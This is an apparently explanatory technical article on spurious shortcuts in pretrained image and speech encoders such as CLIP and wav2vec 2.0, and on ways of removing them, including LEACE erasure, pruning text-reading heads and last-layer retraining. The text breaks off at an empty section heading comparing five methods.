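The logo contributes 0.8 of the score of 1, so the probe gets the answer wrong when the logo indicates the wrong class. If the encoder represented both features equally strongly, as (object, logo), the weights would be (0.5, 0.5) and the last two photographs would score 0, a tie. The shortcut comes from the training photographs, but the probe misclassifies these two photographs because the encoder doubles the logo.

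Adding the last two kinds of photograph to the training data would solve the problem, since only the weights (1, 0) give all four kinds the right score. If such photographs are rare, a probe that tolerates some errors may still give the logo some weight. More data would not help with the encoder that blends both features into one number, (object + 4 × logo) / √5. A pickup with a logo gets a higher number than a garbage truck without one but a lower number than a garbage truck with one, so no single threshold separates the classes.

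### Trucks with logos and fish with people

Kauffmann and colleagues measured the accuracy of truck and fish probes built on CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet's labels. They tested the truck probes with and without pasted logos, and used an object detector to find the fish photographs with people in them. These are the accuracies in the preprint's tables:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
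|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

CLIP classified trucks most accurately on the ordinary test but did worse than the network trained with labels once every photograph had a logo. Its accuracy fell by 4.5 points, as errors rose from 60 to 78. The pattern of these errors is more convincing than their number, because in 43 of the 78 (55.1%) the probe labeled another kind of truck as a garbage truck. For the other three encoders, that share was below 15%, close to the 12.5% expected if errors were spread evenly across the eight classes.

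The preprint is not entirely consistent about these figures. Its supplementary text gives CLIP 86.6% on the original trucks and ranks it worst of the four on trucks with logos, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins score lower in the tables.

The fish results are much harder to interpret. Every encoder was less accurate on photographs with people than it was overall, and Barlow Twins dropped the most, from 83.1% to 75.6%. But accuracy on photographs without people was also lower than overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is an average over the two groups, so it can't be higher than both unless something else changed. Kauffmann and colleagues reweighted the photographs with people so that common classes counted less, which must explain part of the drop.

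Comparing results on images with people to results on images without them is more informative. CLIP, SimCLR and the network trained with labels all did slightly worse on images without people, so their drops are not evidence that people misled them. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on images with people, by 5.5 points.

The errors give some further support. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, they chose one of the six classes in which people are most common more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels. Some of these mistakes would happen anyway, because most photographs with people come from those six classes and some of the fish look alike.

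### Shortcuts that nobody can see

Besides visible shortcuts such as logos, encoders pick up traces of how a camera took a photograph and how software saved it. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of these traces with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which depends on similarity even more directly than an SVM does. For each test photograph, the team processed training photographs of the same class in the same way, for example with the same JPEG compression, and processed those of other classes differently. Then they reversed the arrangement. If processing had no effect on the encoder's output, accuracy would be the same both times, so the gap between the two accuracies measures how much processing interferes with classification.

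The gap was larger for encoders trained on ImageNet-21k than for those trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-21k also has a slightly stronger link between an image's class and its JPEG settings (0.067 compared with 0.047, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one). Because the datasets differ in other ways, Stojnić and colleagues also created the link themselves. They recompressed ImageNet-1k with 22 combinations of settings, tied the settings to the classes to varying degrees, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the link grew stronger, compression interfered more with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Resizing and the make of camera also became easier to identify from the networks' embeddings, although the team had not tied either to the classes.

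A classifier built on such an encoder could inherit this sensitivity without its developer seeing anything wrong in the photographs. This would matter if, for example, one hospital or factory saved its images differently and also had more positive cases.

Larger systems that include an encoder can show the same weakness. *SpurLens* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. It compared their accuracy on the 100 photographs of an object with the strongest spurious cues and the 100 with the weakest. The gap was about as large as for the complete model, which suggests that the encoder is at least partly responsible. However, the same cues may have appeared alongside the object in the classifiers' training photographs, so some of the gap could come from that training.

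### Fine-tuning on data without the spurious feature

Instead of training a probe, developers often fine-tune the whole network on their own images. One might expect this to remove a shortcut if the new images are free of it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why it may not. For a linear classifier with a logistic loss, the gradient for one training example is

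(σ(⟨w, x_i⟩) − y_i) x_i,

where σ turns the score into a probability and y_i is the correct label, 0 or 1. The gradient is a multiple of the example x_i, so training can change the weights only in directions that the examples contain. Any reliance on a feature outside those directions survives. With fewer examples than input values, which is common in fine-tuning, there are always such directions.

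Suppose a developer starts with the toy probe's weights (0.2, 0.4) and fine-tunes on photographs with the logo's corner cropped out, so the logo entry is always 0. Training raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. With the final weights (1, 0.4), a pickup with a logo scores −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, which is still correct, but a logo twice as prominent would raise the score to 0.6 and make the answer wrong. Removing the spurious feature from the new data can therefore preserve the shortcut the developer wanted to avoid. If the developer had instead included logos on half of the trucks of each kind, training would have reduced the second weight to 0. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, would also weaken the shortcut over time.

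To test this in deep networks, Salman and colleagues put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and adapted it to other image collections that had no squares. They then measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified photograph made the network misclassify it. Networks pretrained on images with the squares were more sensitive to them than networks pretrained without them. The effect was strong when they retrained only the last layer and weaker when they fine-tuned every layer. With full fine-tuning, it was weaker still for several other network designs.

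The team also put squares on random images in the new data, so that the square was no longer correlated with any class. Fine-tuning every layer on this data removed the shortcut, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

A yellow square is artificial, so they repeated the test with more natural features:

- A network learned to tell dogs from cats on photographs where people appeared with dogs but never with cats. Even after full fine-tuning on photographs without people, it remained highly sensitive to the presence of people.
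- A network learned to judge age from faces, with four times as many old men as young men and the reverse for women. After fine-tuning on women only, balanced by age, it still tended to judge men as old.
- ImageNet networks associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence". After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, overlaying the pattern pushed the predictions toward one class. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone didn't react this way.

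The last result is the most relevant to foundation models because nobody planted the shortcut. The shortcut also remained after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so a large amount of new data is not enough to remove it if none of that data contains the feature.

### Fine-tuning on data with the spurious feature

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness, which they expected to depend less on gender. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 photographs to recognise 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the network wrongly reported the attribute.

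The network pretrained on gender was more biased than all three others for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, and when it was harder to see than gender. The inherited bias also shrank as the fine-tuning data grew, and the choice of starting network no longer mattered with about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

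Small changes to the new data had a large effect. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a network pretrained with MoCo, a contrastive method, wrongly reported eye bags much more often for men:

| Women's share of eye bags in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy (AUC; guessing scores 0.5) | Excess false alarms for men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test data) | 0.88 | 46 points |
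| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Giving extra weight to existing photographs also worked, but less well. At an effective share of 40%, the excess was still 17 points. Not all of the original 46 points came from MoCo, because the classifier also learns the link directly from data in which eye bags are correlated with being male.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent shortcuts because they froze most of the network's layers. Freezing does matter, but the dog and chain-link results also held when every layer was trainable. A more likely reason is that the celebrity photographs included both men and women, so the network made errors that fine-tuning could correct. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave the network no chance to make and correct errors about chain-link fences.

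Fine-tuning may change a network very little, even when all layers can be updated. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an attention head in an ImageNet-pretrained network that focused on the upper left corner of chest X-rays, which often contained writing. On 123 of 200 X-rays, the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image. After they fine-tuned all 12 layers, this was still true for 121 of the 123.

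This is not very surprising with only 200 images and small training steps, particularly in the earlier layers. It also doesn't show that any diagnosis depended on the writing. When the team switched the head off in another X-ray classifier, 5% of predictions changed, and changes were no more common on the affected X-rays. Switching off three such heads changed 10%, again with no clear difference. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other parts of the network carry the same information, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that hardly uses the writing. They also painted out the corner and found that the head then paid more attention to the lungs. It would be more useful to test whether the diagnosis changed.

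### Ten CLIP models with different biases

If downstream models inherit their encoders' flaws, a more biased encoder should lead to a more biased system. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten versions of CLIP that had similar ImageNet accuracy but different levels of social bias, such as retrieving the right caption more often for one gender. They connected each version to the same language model through a small network and trained only that network to caption images and answer questions about them.

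They then compared bias before and after in 28 combinations of measures and groups. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). The systems' internal representations of the images had also become more alike, with an average similarity of 0.994, up from 0.940 for the original encoders. The team argues that adapting to the same language model makes different encoders converge, so their original biases hardly matter.

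This is reasonable evidence against a simple, reliable link, but ten models are too few to reveal a moderate one, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The design also can't detect a flaw that all ten encoders share. If every CLIP model reads text in images, every system built on one may do the same, and comparing those systems would not reveal the flaw. Ramos and colleagues would have needed a test like the pasted logo to find it.

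### Silent recordings in clinical speech data

Researchers also try to detect illnesses from speech, often with few patients and pretrained encoders. Earlier work found that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease almost perfectly from the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran a similar test on five other collections. They used a speech detector to keep only the non-speech segments, then trained classifiers on embeddings from wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder that learns largely from unlabelled audio. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on 88 hand-designed acoustic measures, such as pitch and loudness.

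These are F1 scores, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size:

| Collection and task | wav2vec 2.0, full audio | wav2vec 2.0, silence | Hand-designed, full audio | Hand-designed, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, slurred speech (dysarthria) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
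| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the task was to identify where each recording was made. The classifier did this well using only silence, which confirms that wav2vec 2.0 represents the recording conditions. In TORGO, those conditions probably differ between patients and healthy speakers, since silence alone was enough to tell the two groups apart. Removing background noise from the silent segments lowered the wav2vec 2.0 scores from 0.90 to 0.71 for TORGO and from 0.89 to 0.66 for UCLASS.

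The hand-designed measures gave the same 0.90 for silence in TORGO, so the encoder didn't create this shortcut. Background noise in the recordings is correlated with diagnosis, and both kinds of features preserve that noise. An encoder that discarded it would have kept the classifier from using the shortcut, but nothing in wav2vec 2.0's training taught it to ignore the effects of a hospital's microphone.

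The evidence is weaker for the other collections. About 76% of the participants in DAIC-WoZ were not depressed, so a rule that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with that mix, the same as the hand-designed measures scored on silence. For MDVR-KCL, silence was much less useful than the full audio. The test sets are also small. A fifth of TORGO's 15 speakers is only three people.

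The "silent" segments may also contain some speech. A detector that misses faint or slurred speech would leave more of it in the patients' segments, and a classifier could legitimately use that speech to identify patients. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify the exact source of the cues. Recording patients and healthy speakers in the same room with the same microphone would remove the most obvious possible source.

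## Removing a shortcut from an encoder or its embeddings

Fine-tuning can leave an inherited shortcut in place if the new images don't contain the spurious feature. Developers can instead remove the feature before it reaches a classifier by editing the embeddings, switching off parts of the encoder or, in zero-shot use, changing the prompts.

### Subtracting a direction

Projection is the simplest edit. The developer estimates a direction v of length 1 for the unwanted feature and subtracts each embedding's component along it:

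x′ = x − (v · x) v.

In the toy encoder that outputs (object, 2 × logo), a garbage truck with a logo has the embedding (1, 2). The logo's direction is exactly (0, 1), and the embedding's component along it is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0, 1) removes the logo and leaves (1, 0), which still represents the truck.

Now suppose the developer's estimate is (0.6, 0.8). The embedding's component along this direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), so some of the logo remains and the object entry now has the sign of a pickup. The edit also moves every embedding onto a single line, where garbage trucks lie at −0.4 and 2 and pickups at −2 and 0.4, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of truck.

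### Where the direction comes from

With CLIP, a developer can get a direction from text alone, for example by subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a truck" from that of "a photo of a truck with a logo". This needs no labelled images, but CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions, so a direction from text may not fit the images well. Bhalla and colleagues found that words with opposite meanings do not have opposite embeddings in CLIP. Removing the direction for "day" might therefore leave much of "night" in place.

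A developer can also estimate a feature's direction from labelled images, by subtracting the average embedding of images without the feature from the average embedding of images with it. This goes wrong when the feature is correlated with the task. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is 1 for garbage trucks and −1 for pickups, and the second is 2 for images with a logo and −2 for images without one. If there are equal numbers of garbage trucks and pickups, and 80% of the garbage trucks but only 20% of the pickups have a logo, the average embedding is (0.6, 2) with a logo and (−0.6, −2) without one. The difference, (1.2, 4), points partly towards garbage trucks. If every garbage truck had a logo and no pickup did, the difference would be (2, 4), and removing that direction would turn every embedding into (0, 0).

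Pairs of images avoid this problem. If the developer pastes a logo onto a copy of each photograph, the truck stays the same and the difference is (0, 4), which gives the exact direction. But this works only for features that someone can add to an image without changing anything else, which excludes most of the features that mark an image as coming from a particular hospital. A learned dictionary also gives a direction for each of its entries.

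All these methods assume that a feature shifts every embedding in roughly the same direction. Bhalla and colleagues tested a related assumption by placing two photographs in opposite corners of a blank image. The combined image's embedding was close to a weighted sum of the two photographs' separate embeddings, with weights of 0.48 and 0.45 for ImageNet photographs. The cosine similarity between this sum and the combined image's embedding was 0.76, so the assumption holds only approximately.

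### Closed-form erasure

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for removing a labelled feature from embeddings. It is based on a proof that linear probes cannot learn to predict a feature if the average embedding is the same with and without it. A group's average linear score equals the score of its average embedding, so every linear score then has the same average in both groups. With the usual training losses, a probe does best by giving the same answer for every embedding.

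Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding. The matrix W rescales the embeddings so they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no feature, LEACE removes a single direction. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and projects out the direction the probe used. On 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, the older method removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17.

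The same study erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The refitted result is more relevant to developers, who normally train a downstream classifier on the embeddings they receive. Erasure makes gender unpredictable across all the biographies together, but a classifier can still recognise male and female nurses at different rates.

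### When the feature is correlated with the task

The trucks show why erasing a feature across the whole dataset can be a problem. These are the embeddings when 80% of garbage trucks and 20% of pickups have logos:

| Photograph | Share of photographs | Original | After LEACE | After erasing within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck, logo | 40% | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 1.2) |
| Garbage truck, no logo | 10% | (1, −2) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 1.2) |
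| Pickup, logo | 10% | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −1.2) |
| Pickup, no logo | 40% | (−1, −2) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −1.2) |

After LEACE, photographs with and without logos have the same average embedding, (0, 0). But garbage trucks with logos, the most common kind, are now close to the pickups, so any noise in the object entry would cause mistakes on them. The embeddings also still contain information about the logo. From lowest to highest, the remaining values belong to photographs with a logo, without one, with one and without one, so a small neural network can separate the two groups even though a single threshold cannot.

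The edit in the last column replaces each photograph's logo entry with the average for that kind of truck, 1.2 or −1.2. This removes only the differences between photographs of the same kind of truck. The embedding then contains no information about the logo beyond what the kind of truck implies.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If the feature is correlated with the task, any edit that hides the feature from linear probes both in the whole dataset and within each class must also remove the linear signal for the task. The paper also introduced TC-LEACE, the variant of LEACE in the last column. Fitting it requires labels for both the task and the feature, but applying it to new embeddings requires no labels.

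They tested both edits on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the edits were meant to erase signs of a chest tube, or drain. About 88% of the scans with a tube showed a collapsed lung, versus 11% of those without. The scores below (AUC, where guessing gives 0.5) are for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
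|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Collapsed lung, only scans without a tube, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, among scans with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among scans with the same diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

He and colleagues wanted to protect patients' privacy when hospitals share embeddings, but their results also matter for removing shortcuts. A detector is most useful for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has treated yet, and the third row comes closest to measuring performance on them. Both edits made the linear probe worse at detecting these cases, LEACE by 0.078 and TC-LEACE by 0.032. Before the edits, the probe detected treated cases better than untreated ones, by 0.063. LEACE reversed this gap,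 so the probe detected treated cases worse by 0.194, as in the truck example. TC-LEACE roughly halved the original gap, to 0.033.

A third method, which subtracts from each embedding the average shift associated with that patient's own tube status, made the tube easier to detect. Because the edit depends on whether the patient has a tube, it can add that information to other parts of the embedding. Across three encoders, a small neural network's score for detecting the tube among scans with the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original embeddings.

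The X-ray results come from a single pair of features, and each test set had only 34 scans with a tube but no collapsed lung. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes in celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, most of which were weakly correlated. On these pairs, LEACE did little harm to task performance, and TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only among the most strongly correlated ones.

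### What erasure leaves for other classifiers

LEACE guarantees only that linear probes can't recover the erased attribute from the data used to fit the edit. In the celebrity experiment, He and colleagues erased one attribute at a time from the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder. Linear probes trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, but small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

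A developer who checks the edit with a linear probe would conclude that it worked, although a small neural network could still use the feature. *LEACE* acknowledges this limit and conjectures that nobody can hide a feature from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

### Removing feature maps from CLIP

Developers can also remove a feature inside the encoder, before it mixes with others. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP that relied on truck logos. A network of this kind scans an image with many small filters, each of which produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. The team took an early layer, removed the maps that responded most strongly to text, and built truck classifiers on the pruned encoders. These are the accuracies in the 2024 preprint:

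| Maps removed | Original photographs | Photographs with an added logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

The test set has 400 photographs, so each accounts for 0.25 points of accuracy. Removing one map increased the number of correctly classified photographs in the logo version by 13, compared with 18 at best, which suggests that a few maps account for most of the logo's effect. Removing 5 or 10 maps closed the accuracy gap between the two versions without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. Removing 20 also closed the gap, but lowered accuracy on the originals by 3.8 points, presumably because some of the extra maps help to recognise trucks.

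The developer has to choose how many maps to prune, which requires photographs with and without the artifact. These should be different from the photographs used for the final test. The added logo resembled the one on the garbage trucks, so the experiment does not show how well the pruned encoder resists other writing. The preprint also gives no pruning results for the fish task or for PubMedCLIP, where writing on X-rays contributed to false alarms.

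### Switching off the heads that read text

Many newer CLIP encoders are vision transformers, in which attention heads pass information from the image patches to the class token. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that pass on information about printed words.

One study added the name of a wrong object to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then trained linear probes on the class token after each layer of several CLIP models. Probes for the real object improved gradually from layer to layer. Probes for the printed word did badly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network. Those trained after the last layer identified the word with more than 99% accuracy.

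The team then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to the text. If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to patches and 0.3 to those with text, its share is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, had far higher shares than the rest. A program went through the heads from the highest share to the lowest and switched off each one whose removal improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text. It stopped before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by a full point, or after skipping too many heads in a row. Switching off a head set its contribution to the class token to zero and left the patches' computations unchanged.

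The program switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose by up to 22 points on the ImageNet classes and by up to 31 points across all the tests, which included photographs of real objects with written labels. On ordinary datasets, accuracy usually changed by less than one point. The largest losses were 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 points on food, both for the same model. Hufe and colleagues also tested the heads' role directly and found that printed words had less influence when they shifted the heads' attention from the patches to the class token, and more when they shifted it back.

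This search needs labelled photographs. Liu and colleagues avoid labels by training a separate sparse dictionary for each head and examining the images that activate each entry. If the images look alike, the entry probably represents an object, but if they look unrelated, they may have text in common. The team combines this check with a measure of how much each entry depends on patches where they inserted text.

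Their method turns the selected heads' attention away from the patches. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of images with misleading text, it improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1%. A more selective version first records how strongly each head responds to images without text. It then suppresses the head only when its response to a new image is unusually strong:

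(φ − μ) / σ > θ.

Here φ is the size of the head's contribution, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on text-free images, and θ is a threshold. This preserves more of the encoder's normal behaviour on images without text. But it would not help a program that reads street signs, because the signs are likely to trigger the suppression.

### Changing the prompts

In zero-shot classification, the developer can remove the shortcut from the caption embeddings and leave the image embeddings unchanged. The caption "garbage truck" had the embedding (0.6, 0.8) earlier, where the second number is for the logo. Its dot product with the embedding of a garbage truck photograph is 2.2 if the truck has a logo and −1 if it doesn't. Projecting the logo direction out of the caption embedding leaves (0.6, 0), and both dot products become 0.6. Projecting it out of the image embeddings instead would give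 the same dot products.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) leaves CLIP unchanged and instead trains one extra token, the prefix, to go directly before the class name in the prompt. Training penalises the prefix for changing the meaning of the original words. The study also tested other positions. Placing the prefix at the beginning of the prompt raised accuracy on photographs with real misleading text from 46.8% to 63.1%, while average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.5%. Placing it at the end gave a smaller gain on the photographs with misleading text, to 55.7%.

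Changing prompts is easy, but it protects only systems that compare images with captions. A linear probe receives the image embedding directly, so a truck probe could still use the logo.

### Editing a dictionary description

SpLiCE describes a CLIP embedding as a weighted list of words, so a developer can remove a concept by setting the weights of its words to zero. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the words for glasses in photographs of celebrities, and measured how well classifiers could still recognise glasses and gender:

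| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The edit affected glasses much more than gender, but the linear probe still lost four points on gender. Even before any deletion, replacing CLIP's embeddings with the word descriptions had lowered zero-shot accuracy on glasses from 0.91 to 0.88.

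They also used the method to weaken the background shortcut in their Waterbirds probe by deleting the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and all two-word phrases containing "forest". The probe then recognised 60% of waterbirds on land, up from 48%, while its accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. The remaining errors may come from land words they did not list, or from other words correlated with land.

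### The cost for tasks that need the feature

The X-ray results, like the experiment with glasses, show that an edit can hinder developers who need the deleted feature. A hospital might want to use the same embeddings to find scans with chest tubes, for example to check that staff have positioned the tubes correctly. After LEACE, a linear probe's score for finding tubes among scans with the same diagnosis fell from 0.822 to 0.606, but a more flexible classifier still scored 0.771. The edit could therefore hinder a developer who has a legitimate reason to detect tubes and uses a linear probe, while a neural network trained for another task could still use the tubes as a shortcut.

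Removing a shortcut can also remove a useful ability, and reading is the clearest example for CLIP. An encoder that ignores printed words is safer for recognising objects but worse at reading signs, packaging or the letter that marks a patient's right side on an X-ray. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models for uses where the risk of manipulation through text outweighs the value of reading it. The small losses reported for the edited encoders were measured on recognising objects, aircraft or food, which rarely requires reading, so they are little evidence of how much reading ability was lost.

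A simple way to measure how much reading ability the repair removes would be to run the film-review test from the original CLIP paper on an encoder before and after pruning, or with and without its text-reading heads. Questions about signs and labels in photographs would be closer to everyday use. The blur that made anomaly detectors more stable needs a similar test on products whose defects are fine scratches.

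## Repairing the shared encoder or each classifier built on it

Deleting a feature from a shared encoder affects every classifier built on it, including those that need the feature. The alternative is to leave the encoder unchanged and repair each classifier separately.

### The case for repairing the encoder

Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the encoder, ideally while its developers are still building it, mainly because this avoids repeated work. If ten hospitals build classifiers on PubMedCLIP, each has to find and remove the reliance on writing separately. A single repair of PubMedCLIP would serve all of them, including teams unaware of the problem.

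They add that a flaw can persist in a foundation model long after people discover it, because new versions appear only occasionally and retraining is expensive. This is a good reason to get the model right the first time, but a weaker one when a small edit can fix the flaw. For example, removing the few feature maps in CLIP that respond to text required no retraining of the encoder.

Repairing a shared encoder can help a classifier whose developer does nothing. With the toy encoder that outputs (object, 2 × logo), the probe with weights (0.2, 0.4) misclassified garbage trucks without logos and pickups with logos. If the encoder's developer sets the logo entry to zero, the same probe scores every garbage truck 0.2 and every pickup −0.2, so it classifies all four kinds of photograph correctly.

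The same repair can also break a working system. On the original photographs, the scores were 1 and −1. After the repair, a program that acts only on scores above 0.5 would ignore every garbage truck until someone changed the threshold. Most developers would therefore have to retest their classifiers after a change to the encoder, and many would have to refit them.

### The case for repairing each classifier

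The strongest reason to repair classifiers individually is that a shortcut in one may be useful evidence in another. Suppose a second developer trains a probe on the toy encoder to find photographs with a logo, and its weights are (0, 0.5). Setting the encoder's logo entry to zero gives every photograph a score of 0, which makes this probe useless. If the first developer instead changes the truck probe's weights to (1, 0), both classifiers work.

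The developer of a classifier also knows what it is for, whereas the developer of an encoder has to guess how people will use it. Many users cannot change the encoder. A customer who receives only embeddings from a company's server can subtract a direction from them or retrain a classifier on them, but cannot remove feature maps from the encoder.

Downstream repair works only if the developer knows about the shortcut, or at least looks for one, and the embeddings keep the relevant feature separate from the spurious one. The blended toy encoder does not keep them separate.

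### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the simplest downstream repairs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works:

1. The developer labels images by class and by whether they contain the spurious feature. For the trucks, this gives four groups, one of which is pickups with logos.
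2. The developer builds a balanced set with the same number of images from each group, preferably images that the classifier did not see in training.
3. The developer retrains only the last layer on this set.

DFR assumes that the earlier layers already compute the relevant features and that the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious feature. A linear probe on a pretrained encoder is just this last layer, so DFR here means refitting the probe on balanced data.

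The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. A developer with 800 photographs, only eight of which show pickups with logos, ends up with a balanced set of 32 and leaves the rest unused. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses all the images but gives more weight to the groups on which the model has done worst. It needs group labels for every training and validation image. It also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, because a large network can memorise a small group without learning anything that carries over to new images.

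### Explanation-guided correction

Anders and colleagues introduced class artifact compensation (ClArC) in 2022. It estimates a direction for the spurious feature inside the classifier. The developer needs labels for which images contain the feature, and can try to get them by grouping the classifier's heatmaps by similarity, the procedure that revealed the copyright tags on the horse pictures. The direction is

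v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where a is the output of a chosen layer and q is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for those without. For a yes-or-no label like this, the formula gives the difference between the two average outputs. The developer uses images from a single class so that the direction does not also point towards a class. For garbage trucks, this gives the logo's direction, (0, 1) after scaling to length 1.

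The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

h(a) = a − v (v · (a − z)).

Here z is the average output for images without the feature, which is (1, −2) for garbage trucks. The step sets every photograph's logo entry to −2, as if no truck had a logo. The old probe then scores garbage trucks at −0.6 and pickups at −1. It ranks them correctly but classifies both as pickups, so the developer has to refit it. For deeper networks, Delzer and Bender advise retraining only the layers after the inserted step, since changes to earlier layers could move the feature to a new direction and undo the repair.

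A later version, RR-ClArC, adds a penalty to the training loss instead:

loss = classification loss + λ (∇f(a) · v)².

The term in brackets measures how much the score f changes when a moves along the spurious direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of a linear probe is its weights, so the penalty is λ times the square of the logo's weight, which is 0.16λ for the weights (0.2, 0.4) and zero for (1, 0). Both probes fit the original truck photographs perfectly, so the penalty makes training choose the one that ignores the logo. RR-ClArC can also penalize only some classes, which is useful when a feature is spurious for one class and relevant for another, whereas P-ClArC changes the embeddings of all classes alike.

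Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) repairs the training data. An image generator changes a training image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher, either a person or a trusted model, judges whether the object itself has changed. If the generator erases the logo from a garbage truck and the classifier now predicts "pickup", the teacher still sees a garbage truck, so the developer adds the altered image to the training data with that label. If the generator instead turns the garbage truck into a real pickup, the developer discards the image. CFKD can therefore supply images of garbage trucks without logos even if the original data has none, whereas DFR and Group DRO need examples from every group, and ClArC needs at least one class that has images both with and without the feature.

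Linhardt and colleagues' EGEM takes another approach and prunes Clever Hans strategies preemptively.

### How five methods compared

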